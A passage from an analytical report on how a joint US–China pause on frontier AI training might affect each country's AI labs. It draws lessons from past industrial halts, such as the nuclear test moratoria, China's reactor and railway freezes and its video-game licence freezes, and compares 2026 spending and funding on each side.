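| Loan renewals | Banks extend loans without asking for more security | Banks demand repayment or a founder's personal guarantee |
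| Redemption claims | State funds agree to later listing deadlines | State funds sue soon after a missed deadline |
| Research staff | Senior researchers stay and keep working on training methods | They leave, or move to sales and product work |

Payments would be more informative than announcements. Company registration records and listing prospectuses would show some of these payments, along with the laboratories' loans. Lawsuits are harder to count because Chinese courts have published fewer of their judgments in recent years, so a fall in published cases would not necessarily mean that funds had become more patient.

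Han Kun's 2025 deals give a rough baseline for how often investors extend deadlines. Among those in which one investor's demand could trigger the others', all the earlier investors agreed to a later listing deadline in about 41% of deals, and none did in about a third. These companies were raising new money at the time. If state funds were as willing to extend deadlines for laboratories with no new investors and no new model, that would be good evidence that they were patient.

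The names on a laboratory's technical papers would be a better guide to whether it was keeping its researchers than its total staff numbers, because it might replace 50 departing researchers with 50 salespeople. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model marked the contributors who had already left, and similar lists during a pause would show how much of the team that trained the last model was still there to train the next.

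## What happened when other industries were halted?

The table compares seven cases in which governments or investors had to decide whether to keep paying people whose work had stopped. In six of them, a government imposed or agreed to the halt. In the seventh, the telecoms bust, work stopped because the money ran out.

| Halt | Who paid | Length | Did people know when it would end? | Staff and equipment | Who was stronger afterwards |
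|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Both governments | Just under 3 years | No | US kept its scientists but broke up its test organisation | Soviet Union, for some months |
| US nuclear tests since 1992 | US government | 34 years so far | No | Laboratories survived; some skills disappeared | No clear winner |
| New Chinese nuclear plants, 2011–12 | State-owned companies and banks | 19 months | They knew the conditions, not the date | 25 reactors already under construction kept builders busy | Coastal sites and newer designs |
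| Chinese railways, 2011 | Railways ministry, mostly with borrowed money | Several months | No | Sites stopped; many workers went unpaid | State rail operator, with more debt |
| Gulf of Mexico deepwater drilling, 2010 | Oil companies | 4½ months, then a slow restart | Yes, roughly | Most rigs and crews stayed | Large companies |
| New Chinese video games, 2018 and 2021–22 | Game companies | About 9 and 8 months | No | Large companies sold old games; many small ones closed | Probably the large companies |
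| Telecoms bust, 2000–02 | Shareholders and lenders | About 2 years, with a slow recovery | No | Engineers lost their jobs; the cables stayed | Buyers of cheap networks; Huawei |

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961

In August 1958 President Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop nuclear tests for a year from 31 October and might extend the halt year by year. The Soviet Union stopped a few days after the Americans. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), an official American history by a senior test scientist, describes how the halt affected people who remained on the payroll.

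Money was not the main problem for the weapons laboratories. President Eisenhower told their heads that staff should continue research as vigorously as before. When a member of the Atomic Energy Commission suggested limiting the laboratories to 3,000 people, his colleagues did not act on the idea because of Eisenhower's promise.

At first the scientists had plenty to do. The commission's acting chairman thought they could usefully spend 18 months to two years analyzing the results of recent tests. Norris Bradbury, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, thought a break might be good for general research. But he warned that if the halt lasted more than a couple of years, the laboratory's purpose would no longer be obvious. The Livermore laboratory moved people to work on peaceful uses of nuclear explosions, a nuclear-powered engine and methods of detecting foreign tests.

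How well a Los Alamos team survived depended largely on whether it had related work to do. The radiochemists had old samples to analyse, and the engineers could test reactors for nuclear rockets. The team that measured how a nuclear reaction builds up split in two, so for some time the laboratory was in serious danger of losing its ability to make those measurements. Another team, which had studied the inner workings of thermonuclear devices, had very poor morale by the end.

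The US government took less care of the people and equipment it needed for testing. In August 1959 it disbanded the scientific group that had organised tests in the Pacific. Ogle considered this possibly the most serious step in weakening the country's ability to test in the atmosphere. The government also dismantled most of its test infrastructure in Nevada and the Pacific. Officials had some reason to do so, since they thought atmospheric testing at the Pacific site was very unlikely to resume.

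On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of 45 nuclear tests in 65 days. The United States tested underground two weeks later but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962, after a rushed, expensive effort to rebuild its Pacific operation. Time's *The Atom* reported that the United States still had the larger and better arsenal, but that few in Washington doubted its lead had shrunk badly. Most experts thought the Soviets must have prepared for at least a year. The Soviet bomb designer Andrei Sakharov later recalled that Khrushchev told the scientists of his decision to resume testing in July 1961, less than two months before the first explosion. Both accounts could be right if preparations at the test sites began before the designers knew.

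The Soviet advantage was short-lived, and in 1962 the United States carried out nearly 100 tests, more than the Soviet Union. Governments paid for both programmes, so the source of the money cannot explain why the Soviet Union restarted first. It was ready to test, while the United States had paid its scientists for three years without keeping the rest of the operation ready. An AI laboratory could make the same mistake by keeping its researchers but losing the engineers who run very large training jobs.

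### Paying the weapons laboratories after 1992

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. Congress then passed a law that allowed up to 15 more before October 1996 to fix specific safety and reliability problems, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019). The government conducted none of them. It still needed to know whether its ageing warheads worked, so it had its weapons laboratories find out without exploding any.

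In the mid-1990s the Clinton administration promised about $4.5 billion a year (nearly $10 billion in today's money) for this work, which included simulating explosions on supercomputers and studying fusion with lasers. That amount would cover Anthropic's whole workforce at $1 million per employee, but only about a seventh of Anthropic's computing bill over the next year.

The halt in nuclear testing is probably the best example of a government continuing to pay people during a halt. The weapons laboratories had a strong case for funding because someone had to certify the existing weapons. A paused AI laboratory could make a similar case for studying the safety of models already in use, although it would have to persuade a government that had no comparable stockpile to maintain.

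The money did not preserve every skill. Around 2000 the government needed to make more of a classified warhead material called Fogbank, which it had last produced in the 1980s. It had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Relearning it took years and cost tens of millions of dollars. The testing halt did not cause this loss, because production had stopped earlier, but a team can lose any technique it stops using. Russia and China also stopped testing in the 1990s, so neither could use the American halt to test better weapons.

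### China's freeze on new reactors

On 16 March 2011, five days after the Fukushima accident began in Japan, China's State Council stopped approving new nuclear plants. It also held back four reactors it had already approved but let work continue on 25 others, according to World Nuclear News' *China to develop coastal nuclear power plants*. The government said that before approvals could resume, it would inspect every nuclear site, tighten the approval process, write a national safety plan and revise its targets, according to the Belfer Center's *China's Nuclear Energy Industry, One Year After Fukushima* (2012). The industry therefore knew the conditions for resuming approvals, but not when they would be met.

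The safety assessment took 14 months, and two of the 25 reactors began operating before approvals resumed (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear approvals get closer in China*). In October 2012 the government agreed to approve a few new plants, but only on the coast and with newer designs. Before Fukushima, some energy officials had talked of as many as 40 projects in five years, and at least seven inland provinces had applied for plants (Lan, 2012, *China to resume construction of nuclear plants*). Companies that had prepared inland sites could not build plants on them.

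Construction of two of the four suspended reactors, Fuqing 4 and Yangjiang 4, began within a month of the restart. Construction of the other two, Fuqing 5 and 6, began in 2015. The delay gave China time to adopt a newer and better Chinese design, Hualong One, which these two reactors were the first to use.

The freeze did little damage to reactor builders. A reactor takes five years or more to build, so they already had years of work ahead of them. An AI lab has no comparable backlog, since it would run out of unreleased models within months.

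### When China's railway builders stopped getting paid

China's railways were state-owned, like its reactors, but had much less money. On 23 July 2011, two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. In August, the State Council suspended approvals of new lines "for the time being", according to a statement quoted by DTiNews. Projects already under way were supposed to continue, according to The World's *Train slowdown* (2011).

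By October 2011, builders in China had suspended work on more than 10,000 kilometres of railway because they lacked money, according to Wang Mengshu, an engineer at a state-owned tunnelling company. He told China Daily (*Lack of cash brings rail projects to a standstill*, 2011) that many migrant workers had gone six months without pay and that builders owed large sums to cement and steel suppliers. Rail projects employed about 6 million migrant workers nationwide. At one site in Bazhou, south of Beijing, the workforce fell from about 600 to 20.

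If wages had gone unpaid for six months, as Wang said, the missed payments began in about April, three months before the Wenzhou crash, so the crash cannot be the only cause. The railways ministry already owed more than 2 trillion yuan, as Mass Transit's *China* reported, and its minister had lost his job in a corruption scandal. Wang blamed the end of the government's stimulus money, tighter credit across the economy, and the damage the crash had done to the ministry's reputation with the state-owned banks (China Daily's *Putting high-speed travel back on track* (2011)).

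In the autumn the central government stepped in, making railway bonds more attractive by cutting the tax on their interest and making its backing explicit. In November the ministry reportedly obtained more than 200 billion yuan in new financing. It still planned to spend only 400 billion yuan on construction in 2012, compared with 700 billion in 2010, according to Shine's *High-speed slowdown*. As the economy weakened during 2012, the government raised that year's investment plans several times.

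China went on to build by far the largest high-speed rail network in the world, so the slowdown did no lasting harm to the programme, though it left a larger bill. By September 2014, the national operator that had taken over the ministry's debts owed 3.5 trillion yuan (China Daily, 2015).

If the Chinese state treated AI laboratories as it treated the railways, it would probably rescue them, but only after they had missed payments for several months. When railway funding resumed, the half-built tracks were still there and the industry could hire construction crews again. But a leading AI researcher who had gone six months without pay would have had many offers from richer companies.

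### The drilling ban that cost fewer jobs than expected

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government stopped deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for a planned six months. The ban halted work on 33 rigs. Wells already producing could continue, so oil companies still had income, much as AI companies would in a training pause.

*The Economic Cost of a Moratorium* (2010), from the Institute for Energy Research, which favours more drilling, predicted billions of dollars in lost economic activity. Joseph Mason, an economist at Louisiana State University, expected the Gulf states to lose about 8,000 jobs. An internal government estimate put the possible loss at around 23,000 jobs, but by September officials had lowered this to between 8,000 and 12,000 temporary losses.

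In late August The New York Times reported that only two of the 33 rigs had left the Gulf and that industry-related unemployment claims were in the hundreds. Companies kept most crews because skilled crews are hard to replace and they were waiting to see how long the ban would last. They used the time to repair equipment. More rigs left later, some for Africa.

The economist Joseph Aldy later compared employment in Gulf coast counties with employment elsewhere. He found that the parts of Louisiana most dependent on oil gained jobs and wages overall, so the predicted collapse of local employment did not happen. But Aldy measured the combined effect of the ban and the clean-up, which employed tens of thousands of people at its peak, so the ban itself may still have done harm. An AI pause would not bring similar spending.

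The US government lifted its ban on deepwater drilling in October 2010, more than a month early, but did not issue the first new permit for a well of the kind it had banned until the end of February 2011. Lenders who rely on the official end date of an AI pause could likewise expect training to resume too soon, since a laboratory might have to pass new safety checks first.

Seahawk Drilling was the best-known casualty. It worked in shallow water, where the ban did not apply, but regulators issued permits more slowly there too. Seahawk had little cash and filed for bankruptcy in February 2011. A competitor, Hercules Offshore, bought its 20 rigs for about $105 million. The rigs stayed in the industry and Seahawk's shareholders took the loss. The same would probably happen to the equipment and shareholders of a failed neocloud.

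The ban also led to a contract dispute. The oil company Anadarko tried to stop paying for rigs by declaring force majeure, a contract term that can release a company from its obligations when an event beyond its control makes them impossible to meet. The rig owner Noble sued. A laboratory under a government ban might try the same argument against a take-or-pay contract for chips, but it would be harder to win because the laboratory could still use the chips to serve customers.

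The halt also reduced oil production years later. Production from federal waters in the Gulf fell from about 1.55 million barrels a day in 2010 to 1.25 million in 2013 and did not regain its earlier level until 2016. Ageing fields account for part of the fall, but so does the halt, because wells that companies would have drilled in 2010 were not producing oil in 2012.

### Two freezes on Chinese video games

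China's freezes on video game licences may be the closest parallel to a training pause, because companies could not release new products but could keep selling old ones. A company needs a government licence before it can charge for a game in China. Regulators issued none for about nine months in 2018, during a reorganisation of the responsible agencies, and again issued none from the end of July 2021 until April 2022.

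Small companies suffered most. About 14,000 studios and other games-related businesses closed between July and December 2021, according to the South China Morning Post's *China gaming crackdown*. PCGamesInsider.biz's *14k Chinese games companies reportedly have gone bust due to approval holdup* reports that 18,000 such companies closed in all of 2020, when there was no freeze. At that rate, about 9,000 would have closed in six months anyway, so the excess was about 5,000. Some of those extra closures may have been due to other policies, such as the three-hour weekly limit on online play that the government imposed on children in September.

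Suppose a small studio finished its only game in August 2021, when it had 10 million yuan in the bank and was spending 1.5 million a month. It would have run out of money in March 2022, a month before approvals resumed. With an older game that earned 1 million yuan a month, it would have lasted 20 months.

Tencent, the largest publisher, had many older games, including Honor of Kings, which it had launched in 2015 and which was still one of the most profitable games in the world. Tencent waited about a year and a half for its next important licence, which came in November 2022, yet its income from games in China fell by only about 4% that year. But Perfect World, one of the biggest publishers after Tencent and NetEase, cut staff during the freeze, according to Li's *China’s refusal to approve new games forces gaming companies to cut staff*.

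Total game sales in China rose about 5% in 2018 despite the first freeze. In 2022 they fell about 10%, partly because the economy was weak. Approvals did not return to normal after the second freeze ended either. Regulators had approved only 172 games by the time PC Gamer's *China's tech crackdown is creating a gloomy outlook* (2022) appeared.

Every publisher faced the same ban in the same country, so the difference between companies must come mainly from their savings and existing products. On that evidence, Anthropic and Alibaba would be in a much better position than a start-up in either country. But existing products may protect AI companies less than they protected game publishers. Players may stay with a favourite game for ten years because their friends are there and they have paid for its characters, whereas a business can replace one AI model with another in days.

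### The telecoms bust

In the telecoms bust of 2000–2002, investors lost faith in an industry that was still free to operate. Companies had borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to lay fibre-optic cable, expecting internet traffic to grow almost without limit. Between 1997 and 2001 they spent $90 billion and laid about 39 million miles of fibre in the United States, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas.

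Some of them relied on very bad forecasts. The phone company WorldCom claimed that internet traffic was doubling every three months, when for most of the decade it was doubling about once a year, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*. Over two years, traffic would grow 256-fold at the rate WorldCom claimed, but only about fourfold at the actual rate.

By 2001 the telecom industry had $650 billion of debt, and companies had already defaulted on $14 billion of bonds that year (InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*). More than 60 companies went bankrupt, according to the magazine Communications of the ACM. Equipment makers lost their customers. Shares in JDS Uniphase, which made optical components, and the fibre maker Corning fell more than 90% from their highs of the previous year, according to Bain & Company.

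In mid-2001 only 5% of the fibre in the ground was in use, according to Deseret News. Eight months later, *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame* (Fordahl, 2002) reported that some analysts said most long routes between large cities were filling up quickly. Both claims could be true, because if the owner of a 100-strand cable has connected equipment to only five strands, 95% of the fibre is idle even when those five are full. These analysts thought reckless borrowing had done more harm than a lack of demand. CoreWeave's bond troubles in the autumn of 2026 fit that explanation.

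Telecom companies laid off many of their engineers in the slump of the early 2000s. Nortel, a Canadian equipment maker, cut its workforce from about 95,000 to about 35,000 in two years. Ericsson of Sweden cut its staff roughly in half, but it also raised about $3 billion from shareholders in 2002, which helped it survive. Investors will sometimes finance a company in a slump if they think its industry has a future.

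New owners bought the networks cheaply. A Singaporean state-owned company paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing, which had spent billions on undersea cables. The buyer's partner, Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong, withdrew because US officials had security concerns about its links with China. VSNL, an Indian company, bought another worldwide undersea network for $130 million. Internet companies that later needed capacity, including Google, could rent or buy fibre for far less than it had cost to lay.

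Home broadband, smartphones and video streaming took years to fill the idle fibre, according to ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance*, and American companies did not install large amounts of new fibre again until about 2011. The United States kept most of its domestic network, even though the original investors lost their money.

Western telecoms equipment makers did not recover so well, and their decline is the best historical support for the claim that a slump in the West can help China. Huawei, a private Chinese company, nearly sold itself to Motorola in 2003. The next year, the state-owned China Development Bank offered $10 billion of credit, mainly so that foreign customers could buy Huawei's equipment. By 2012 Huawei had passed Ericsson as the world's largest telecoms equipment maker. Nortel had gone bankrupt in 2009, and one of its leading wireless researchers, Wen Tong,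 later led Huawei's 5G work.

Huawei would probably have grown even without the bust, because its engineers cost less and its home market was expanding quickly. Nortel also damaged itself with an accounting scandal. Huawei could keep improving its products while its rivals cut research, so the case resembles a pause that binds only the United States. If both countries paused, a Chinese laboratory could hire people from a failing American one but could not immediately use them to train a better model.

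### Chips age faster than fibre

Fibre was a good asset to leave idle because it lasts for decades and became more useful in the meantime. Engineers found ways to send more colours of light through the same strand, so a new owner could raise its capacity by replacing only the equipment at each end.

An unused AI chip loses value as newer chips improve. Assuming each year's new chips do 35% more work per dollar, a buyer would pay at most 41% of the original price for an unused chip after three years, and at most 22% after five. The old chip would also use more electricity for the same work, which lowers its value further. If the fibre builders had bought chips instead, most of their equipment would have been nearly worthless by the time demand arrived.

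A pause could slow this decline if chipmakers released new designs less often, and many chips would still be used to serve customers. A data centre's building and grid connection can last for decades, much like a cable network. But chips and servers usually make up more than half of a data centre's cost, and a new owner would have to replace them to train at the frontier.

### Ownership, length and cash

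Government ownership protected people only when the government had decided to keep paying them during the halt. The US weapons laboratories had a presidential promise and later a new mission with its own budget. China's railway builders also worked for the state, but they depended on a ministry with large debts and unfinished projects, and ran short of cash much as the private fibre companies had. Tencent and the large oil companies needed no government help because their existing games and wells kept earning money.

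How a company fared in a halt therefore seems to have depended more on its income during the halt and the debts it had coming due than on who owned it. If the same is true of AI companies, a heavily indebted neocloud and a Chinese start-up waiting for money from a poor city would be in similar danger.

Halts of less than a year mostly eliminated companies that were already short of cash. Builders easily survived China's 19-month reactor freeze because they had other reactors to finish. The American test programme lost capability during a three-year halt, even though its scientists received steady pay. If a training pause lasted that long, money alone would probably not keep a US or Chinese laboratory ready to restart.

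These conclusions are tentative because they rest on seven cases chosen with their outcomes already known. Industries with good records are also easier to study than ones that disappeared, so the selection may make halts look more survivable than they are. No case involved a state-directed industry and a market-financed rival under the same ban, which is the comparison needed to test the claim about China. The nuclear moratorium bound two rivals, but governments funded both.

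The halted products also improved more slowly than AI does. A reactor design that waited 19 months was still worth building, and a game finished in 2021 could still find players in 2022. This difference could be decisive if only the United States paused, because a halt as long as either of China's game freezes could use up the six-to-seven-month US lead that ChinaTalk estimates.

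## Which side would be stronger when training resumed?

A country's strength at restart depends on how soon its laboratories could begin a large training run and how quickly they could expand afterwards. Money can preserve four things they would need:

- working chips, in data centres that still have power and maintenance staff
- experienced teams, including the engineers who keep very large training jobs from failing
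- cash for the first large training run
- suppliers that can expand, from chip factories to makers of power equipment

A lab needs chips, a team and cash at the same time to resume training, so its start date depends on whichever takes longest to restore. If it has the chips and $10 billion ready but needs nine months to rehire engineers, it has to wait that long to start. Suppliers matter more for later models, when the lab wants more chips than it kept through the pause.

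The number of companies that survive is a poor measure of national capacity. Suppose two countries each begin with ten laboratories and a million chips. In the first, seven laboratories fail, but cloud companies buy their equipment, hire most of their engineers and keep 900,000 chips running. In the second, all ten laboratories survive by selling 400,000 chips abroad and moving their researchers to routine products. The first country would be stronger when training resumed, even with only three laboratories left.

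### American and Chinese spending in 2026

A patient funder with little money may preserve less than an impatient one with a lot, so this comparison starts with how much each side spends. In its September report *Examining China's AI Financing*, the US research firm Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about double the 2025 figure. It puts US data-centre investment at around $800 billion. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) totals the October guidance from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion. Meta plans to spend the least of the four, $135–145 billion, which is about as much as Rhodium's total for all Chinese companies.

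A research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, argues that comparing large technology companies exaggerates the gap. It estimates all AI-related spending at about $220 billion in China and $840 billion in the United States, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026). The Chinese figure includes $60 billion for training and running models. If the American figure leaves those costs out, the comparison understates the gap. China's capital spending alone is $160 billion, or 19% of the American total, which is close to Rhodium's ratio.

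If the US spends U and China spends C, US spending would match China's after falling by:

**1 − k × C/U**

At face value, k is 1. Lower Chinese prices for land, labour and electrical equipment raise it. If chips and servers make up 60% of a data centre's cost and everything else costs half as much in China, k is 0.6 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. Limited access to chips lowers k, because Chinese companies often have to use slower ones and cheap buildings cannot replace chips. If they get half as much computing power for each dollar they spend on chips, k is 0.5. Both adjustments are assumptions.

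| Basis for 2026 | China's share of US spending | Fall needed at face value | Adjusted for purchasing power | Adjusted for chip access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium: $139 billion against $800 billion | 17% | 83% | 76% | 91% |
| Forum: $220 billion against $840 billion | 26% | 74% | 63% | 87% |
| Forum: large technology companies only | One-eighth | 88% | 83% | 94% |

Forecasts for 2027 give almost the same result. Rhodium expects $193 billion of Chinese spending, and Bank of America expects up to $1,163 billion from US hyperscalers, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. US spending would again have to fall 83% to match China's.

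Losing outside investors would not cut US spending that far. In the first nine months of 2026, the four largest hyperscalers took in $498 billion in cash from their businesses and spent $496.7 billion on buildings and equipment, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, an article on a Turkish investment site. If cash kept coming in at that rate, they could spend about $660 billion a year without borrowing, nearly five times the Chinese total.

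However, they might choose to cut it that far. The analyst Gil Luria expects hyperscalers to stop building if progress slows, which would take US spending below China's within a year or two. The United States would still have more data centre capacity for some time, because it would start from a much higher base. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, estimate that the United States will have 56 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2026 and China just over 24. These figures cover data centres of all kinds, and published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15.

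The leading laboratories' finances are also far apart. Anthropic received about $117.6 billion before fees from its two share sales in November. That is seven to eight times what DeepSeek raised in its autumn round, which brought in about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek raises $15 billion to challenge Anthropic*, or 105.5 billion yuan by the later count. Anthropic's sales had reached a pace of $81 billion a year by the end of October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). At that pace, its customers pay it $15 billion, about the size of DeepSeek's round, roughly every ten weeks.

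Anthropic also has far larger bills, so this ratio is a poor guide to how long each company would last. It is more useful for comparing what they could spend when training resumed. If the first large training run cost $10 billion, it would use about two-thirds of DeepSeek's autumn round and less than a tenth of what Anthropic raised.

### How far behind Chinese models start

Estimates from 2026 mostly put Chinese models less than a year behind US ones. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that they trailed by "several months or more". That fits ChinaTalk's main estimate of six to seven months. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a report from May, describes the gap as narrower than test scores suggest.

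The gap may have widened since then. US restrictions on renting advanced chips abroad have disrupted Chinese laboratories, according to Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives*. Z.ai has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot warned that its major releases could come more than a year apart instead of every six months.

The effect of a pause on this gap depends on how the agreement defines the limit. If nobody may exceed today's best model, Chinese laboratories can keep training until they match it, which would take about six or seven months at their earlier pace. If each laboratory may not exceed its own best model, the gap stays the same.

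Under the first rule, Chinese laboratories would catch up even if every American company were in excellent financial health. The rule itself would cause the loss of the American lead, so that loss does not support the claim about state money. A shortage of money might even slow the Chinese laboratories down. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying "we simply can't afford to train the largest models". Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, thinks shortages of money will probably hold China back more than shortages of chips in the long run.

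### Six cases

The cases below assume that both countries stop frontier training in January 2027, with nobody allowed to exceed today's best model. They also assume that US chip controls stay in place, nobody cheats and neither government compensates companies. "Forbidden" means a deployment halt.

"Measured" means a fact taken from accounts or contracts, "inferred" means a conclusion drawn from calculations or past halts, and "guessed" means a judgement with little evidence. The last column shows which side's relative position improves, though that side may still be the weaker one.

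| Pause and sales | Which companies last | What happens to capacity | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months, allowed | Nearly all large companies (inferred from measured cash); a few neoclouds fail (inferred) | Grows in both countries as builders finish sites (inferred) | China, in models only (inferred) |
| Six months, forbidden | Hyperscalers and Anthropic (inferred from measured cash); OpenAI (guessed) | Little disappears, but many chips sit idle (inferred) | China, slightly (inferred) |
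| Two years, allowed | Leading laboratories in both countries; weak neoclouds and start-ups fail (inferred) | US keeps most chips under fewer owners; China makes more of its own (inferred) | US in cash, China in models and chip supply (guessed) |
| Two years, forbidden | Large technology companies in both countries; Anthropic only just (inferred); DeepSeek (guessed) | Idle chips lose nearly half their value (inferred) | China (guessed) |
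| Five years, allowed | Large technology companies; Anthropic if its sales hold up (inferred) | Laboratories must replace most chips to train at the frontier (inferred) | China, if it keeps building while the US does not (guessed) |
| Five years, forbidden | Large technology companies, and laboratories that governments or rich owners support (guessed) | Today's chips are nearly worthless (inferred); new building depends on governments (guessed) | China (guessed) |

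Over six months, a ban on sales would cost American labs far more than Chinese ones because the American labs sell far more. Anthropic would lose about $40 billion of revenue at October's pace. Stan reports Rhodium's estimate that all Chinese AI models bring in about $10.7 billion a year in recurring revenue, so Chinese companies would lose about $5 billion in total. Anthropic could absorb its loss, since it would still have around $200 billion after paying out some $46 billion over the six months. The United States would resume training with more chips and much more cash than China, though Chinese models would probably be close to today's best.

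Two years is long enough for chip supply to matter. Chan reported in April that Chinese factories aimed to raise their output of advanced chips fivefold in one to two years, and that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026. US-led export controls keep the factories from buying the best chipmaking machines, so they waste more chips and spend more to make each one. They can't make enough to meet Chinese demand. A pause would reduce demand for training chips while the factories expanded, so China would gain from the extra time even if the state gave its laboratories no support.

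American laboratories should still have more cash than Chinese ones after two years if they can sell existing models. If they cannot, Anthropic would run out of money at about that point, and a hyperscaler or another rich investor would probably have to rescue it. Its chips would stay in the United States, but its researchers might leave, while DeepSeek's might stay together because Liang controls the company. This is the main reason to guess that China would gain. The two-year deployment halt comes closest to the original claim, but DeepSeek would owe its survival mostly to private investors.

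Over five years, outcomes depend heavily on sales. If revenue stayed at October's pace, Anthropic would have more than $30 billion left at the end of 2030, just before its bills shrink. If revenue halved, its money would last about three years. With Chinese models as good as American ones and far cheaper, a large fall in revenue is quite plausible.

Whether either country kept building would matter even more. China would need another 32 gigawatts to match the US total. If it spent $193 billion a year, at an assumed $30 billion per gigawatt, it would add 6.4 gigawatts a year and catch up in five years if the United States built nothing. It would still have less computing power, because many of its chips would be slower. If US companies kept spending even a quarter of what they spend now, they would build about as much as China each year and keep their lead.

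### Why China might gain

A long pause would suit an industry with steady funding, little debt and owners who do not expect quick profits. China Banking News' *Why China believes it will win the global AI race* quotes a Chinese writer, Cheng, who argues that AI costs too much and takes too long to pay off for markets alone to supply enough money. He thinks China's policy banks, guidance funds and stock markets can together provide the "patient capital" it needs. Wang finds that state investors have led some of the largest financing rounds in Chinese AI. Investors also seem willing to put in more money. Reuters' *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* reports that DeepSeek doubled its original target of 50 billion yuan, and that many of the investors are backed by the state or large companies.

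American companies are borrowing much more. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle raised a net $163 billion from debt in the first half of 2026, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025, according to Rhodium. Chinese AI companies rely on selling shares and on bank loans, and have not yet turned to the bond market. They also have other ways to earn back what they spend on chips, such as Tencent and Alibaba using AI to improve advertising and online shopping, which the investment bank Jefferies points out in *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site JRJ. In the second quarter, capital spending was 25% of total sales at the Chinese cloud companies and 33% at their American rivals.

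American shareholders react quickly to bad quarters. The largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter results, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. DeepSeek and ByteDance have no publicly traded shares for investors to sell after a bad quarter.

Tencent and Alibaba are also spending more cash than they bring in. Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan on capital projects in the third quarter, more than in all of 2025, and its free cash flow fell to minus 69 billion, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. Alibaba's was minus 34.5 billion. Like the American hyperscalers, they could restore much of their cash flow by building less, so the pause would not favour them over their rivals.

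Selling shares instead of borrowing helps most when share prices are high, and Stan reports that the STAR 50, Shanghai's index of technology companies, has fallen 43% since late July. Rhodium thinks further expansion in China probably depends on the stock market, and expects any stronger state investment to go mainly to chips. State support can also end before a two-year pause is over. CSIS found that it lasts only one year in 34% of the industries that receive it, and more than a decade in 24.5%.

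### Why the United States might gain

The first argument for an American gain is that American companies already have cash and paying customers. Anthropic raised its $117.6 billion when the Nasdaq was more than 11% below its level in early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). It had 11,900 customers paying at least $100,000 a year at the end of September, up from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI last year and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to Stan. If American investment fell by 90% and Chinese investment stayed the same, the American total would still be more than twice as large.

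The hyperscalers also protect the United States, because they could buy failed neoclouds and keep the chips running. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance could play the same role in China, but together they have much less to spend than the US hyperscalers, and US rules limit which chips they can buy for a restart.

JPMorganChase considers hardware the clearest American advantage and calls the American lead in capital "overwhelming". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in chips, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, although he was defending the administration's export policy. If both sides had to replace their chips after a long pause, American laboratories could probably buy better ones. But the new chips would need electricity, where JPMorganChase thinks China's advantage is growing.

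Shares help to keep teams together in both countries. In Caixin's *China's tech sector catches AI funding fever*, a venture investor says this was one reason DeepSeek raised money. The incentive lasts only as long as employees expect the shares to be worth something. Shares in MiniMax and Z.ai have fallen to about a tenth of their highs, according to City News Service. Anthropic's shares also fell soon after listing but reached a record on 3 December, according to CNA. A pause could reverse Anthropic's advantage in keeping staff, because much of the company's value depends on future models.

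American money would matter most if the pause lasted no more than about two years and allowed sales. In a longer pause, the large cash balances would shrink and the chips would age, so the outcome would depend more on who was willing to keep building.

### The danger of investing too little

Some Chinese commentators worry that China already invests too little. A July 2026 commentary in Caixin Global argues that the United States risks building too much and suffering a crash like the one after the dotcom boom, while China risks building too little and falling permanently behind.

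The argument is that AI's benefits go mostly to its users rather than its developers. A model that saves its users $100 might earn its developer only $20, so if it costs $50 to build, a private company will not build it even though society would gain $50. According to the commentary, the American stock-market bubble is useful because it gets investors to fund such projects anyway. China has no comparable investor enthusiasm. Its companies also face chip shortages and weak consumer demand, and cheap labour gives businesses less reason to replace workers with AI. The commentary recommends filling the gap with state-backed finance and bank loans, even though some of the money would be wasted.

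If this is right, a pause would interrupt the process that keeps the United States ahead. American investors might never again be so willing to pay for AI, whereas China would lose less private enthusiasm. A pause would also give Beijing time to build the computing centres that the commentary recommends. But the same argument counts against the idea that China already has a steady flow of public money that would sustain its laboratories through a pause, because the commentary calls for this money on the grounds that there is too little.

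The commentary is now partly out of date. It had itself predicted that Chinese spending would recover, and two months later Rhodium forecast that this spending would double in 2026. But by Rhodium's figures, China still spends less than a fifth as much as the United States. In October, People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked the public to have more confidence in Chinese AI.

### Terms that would share the losses

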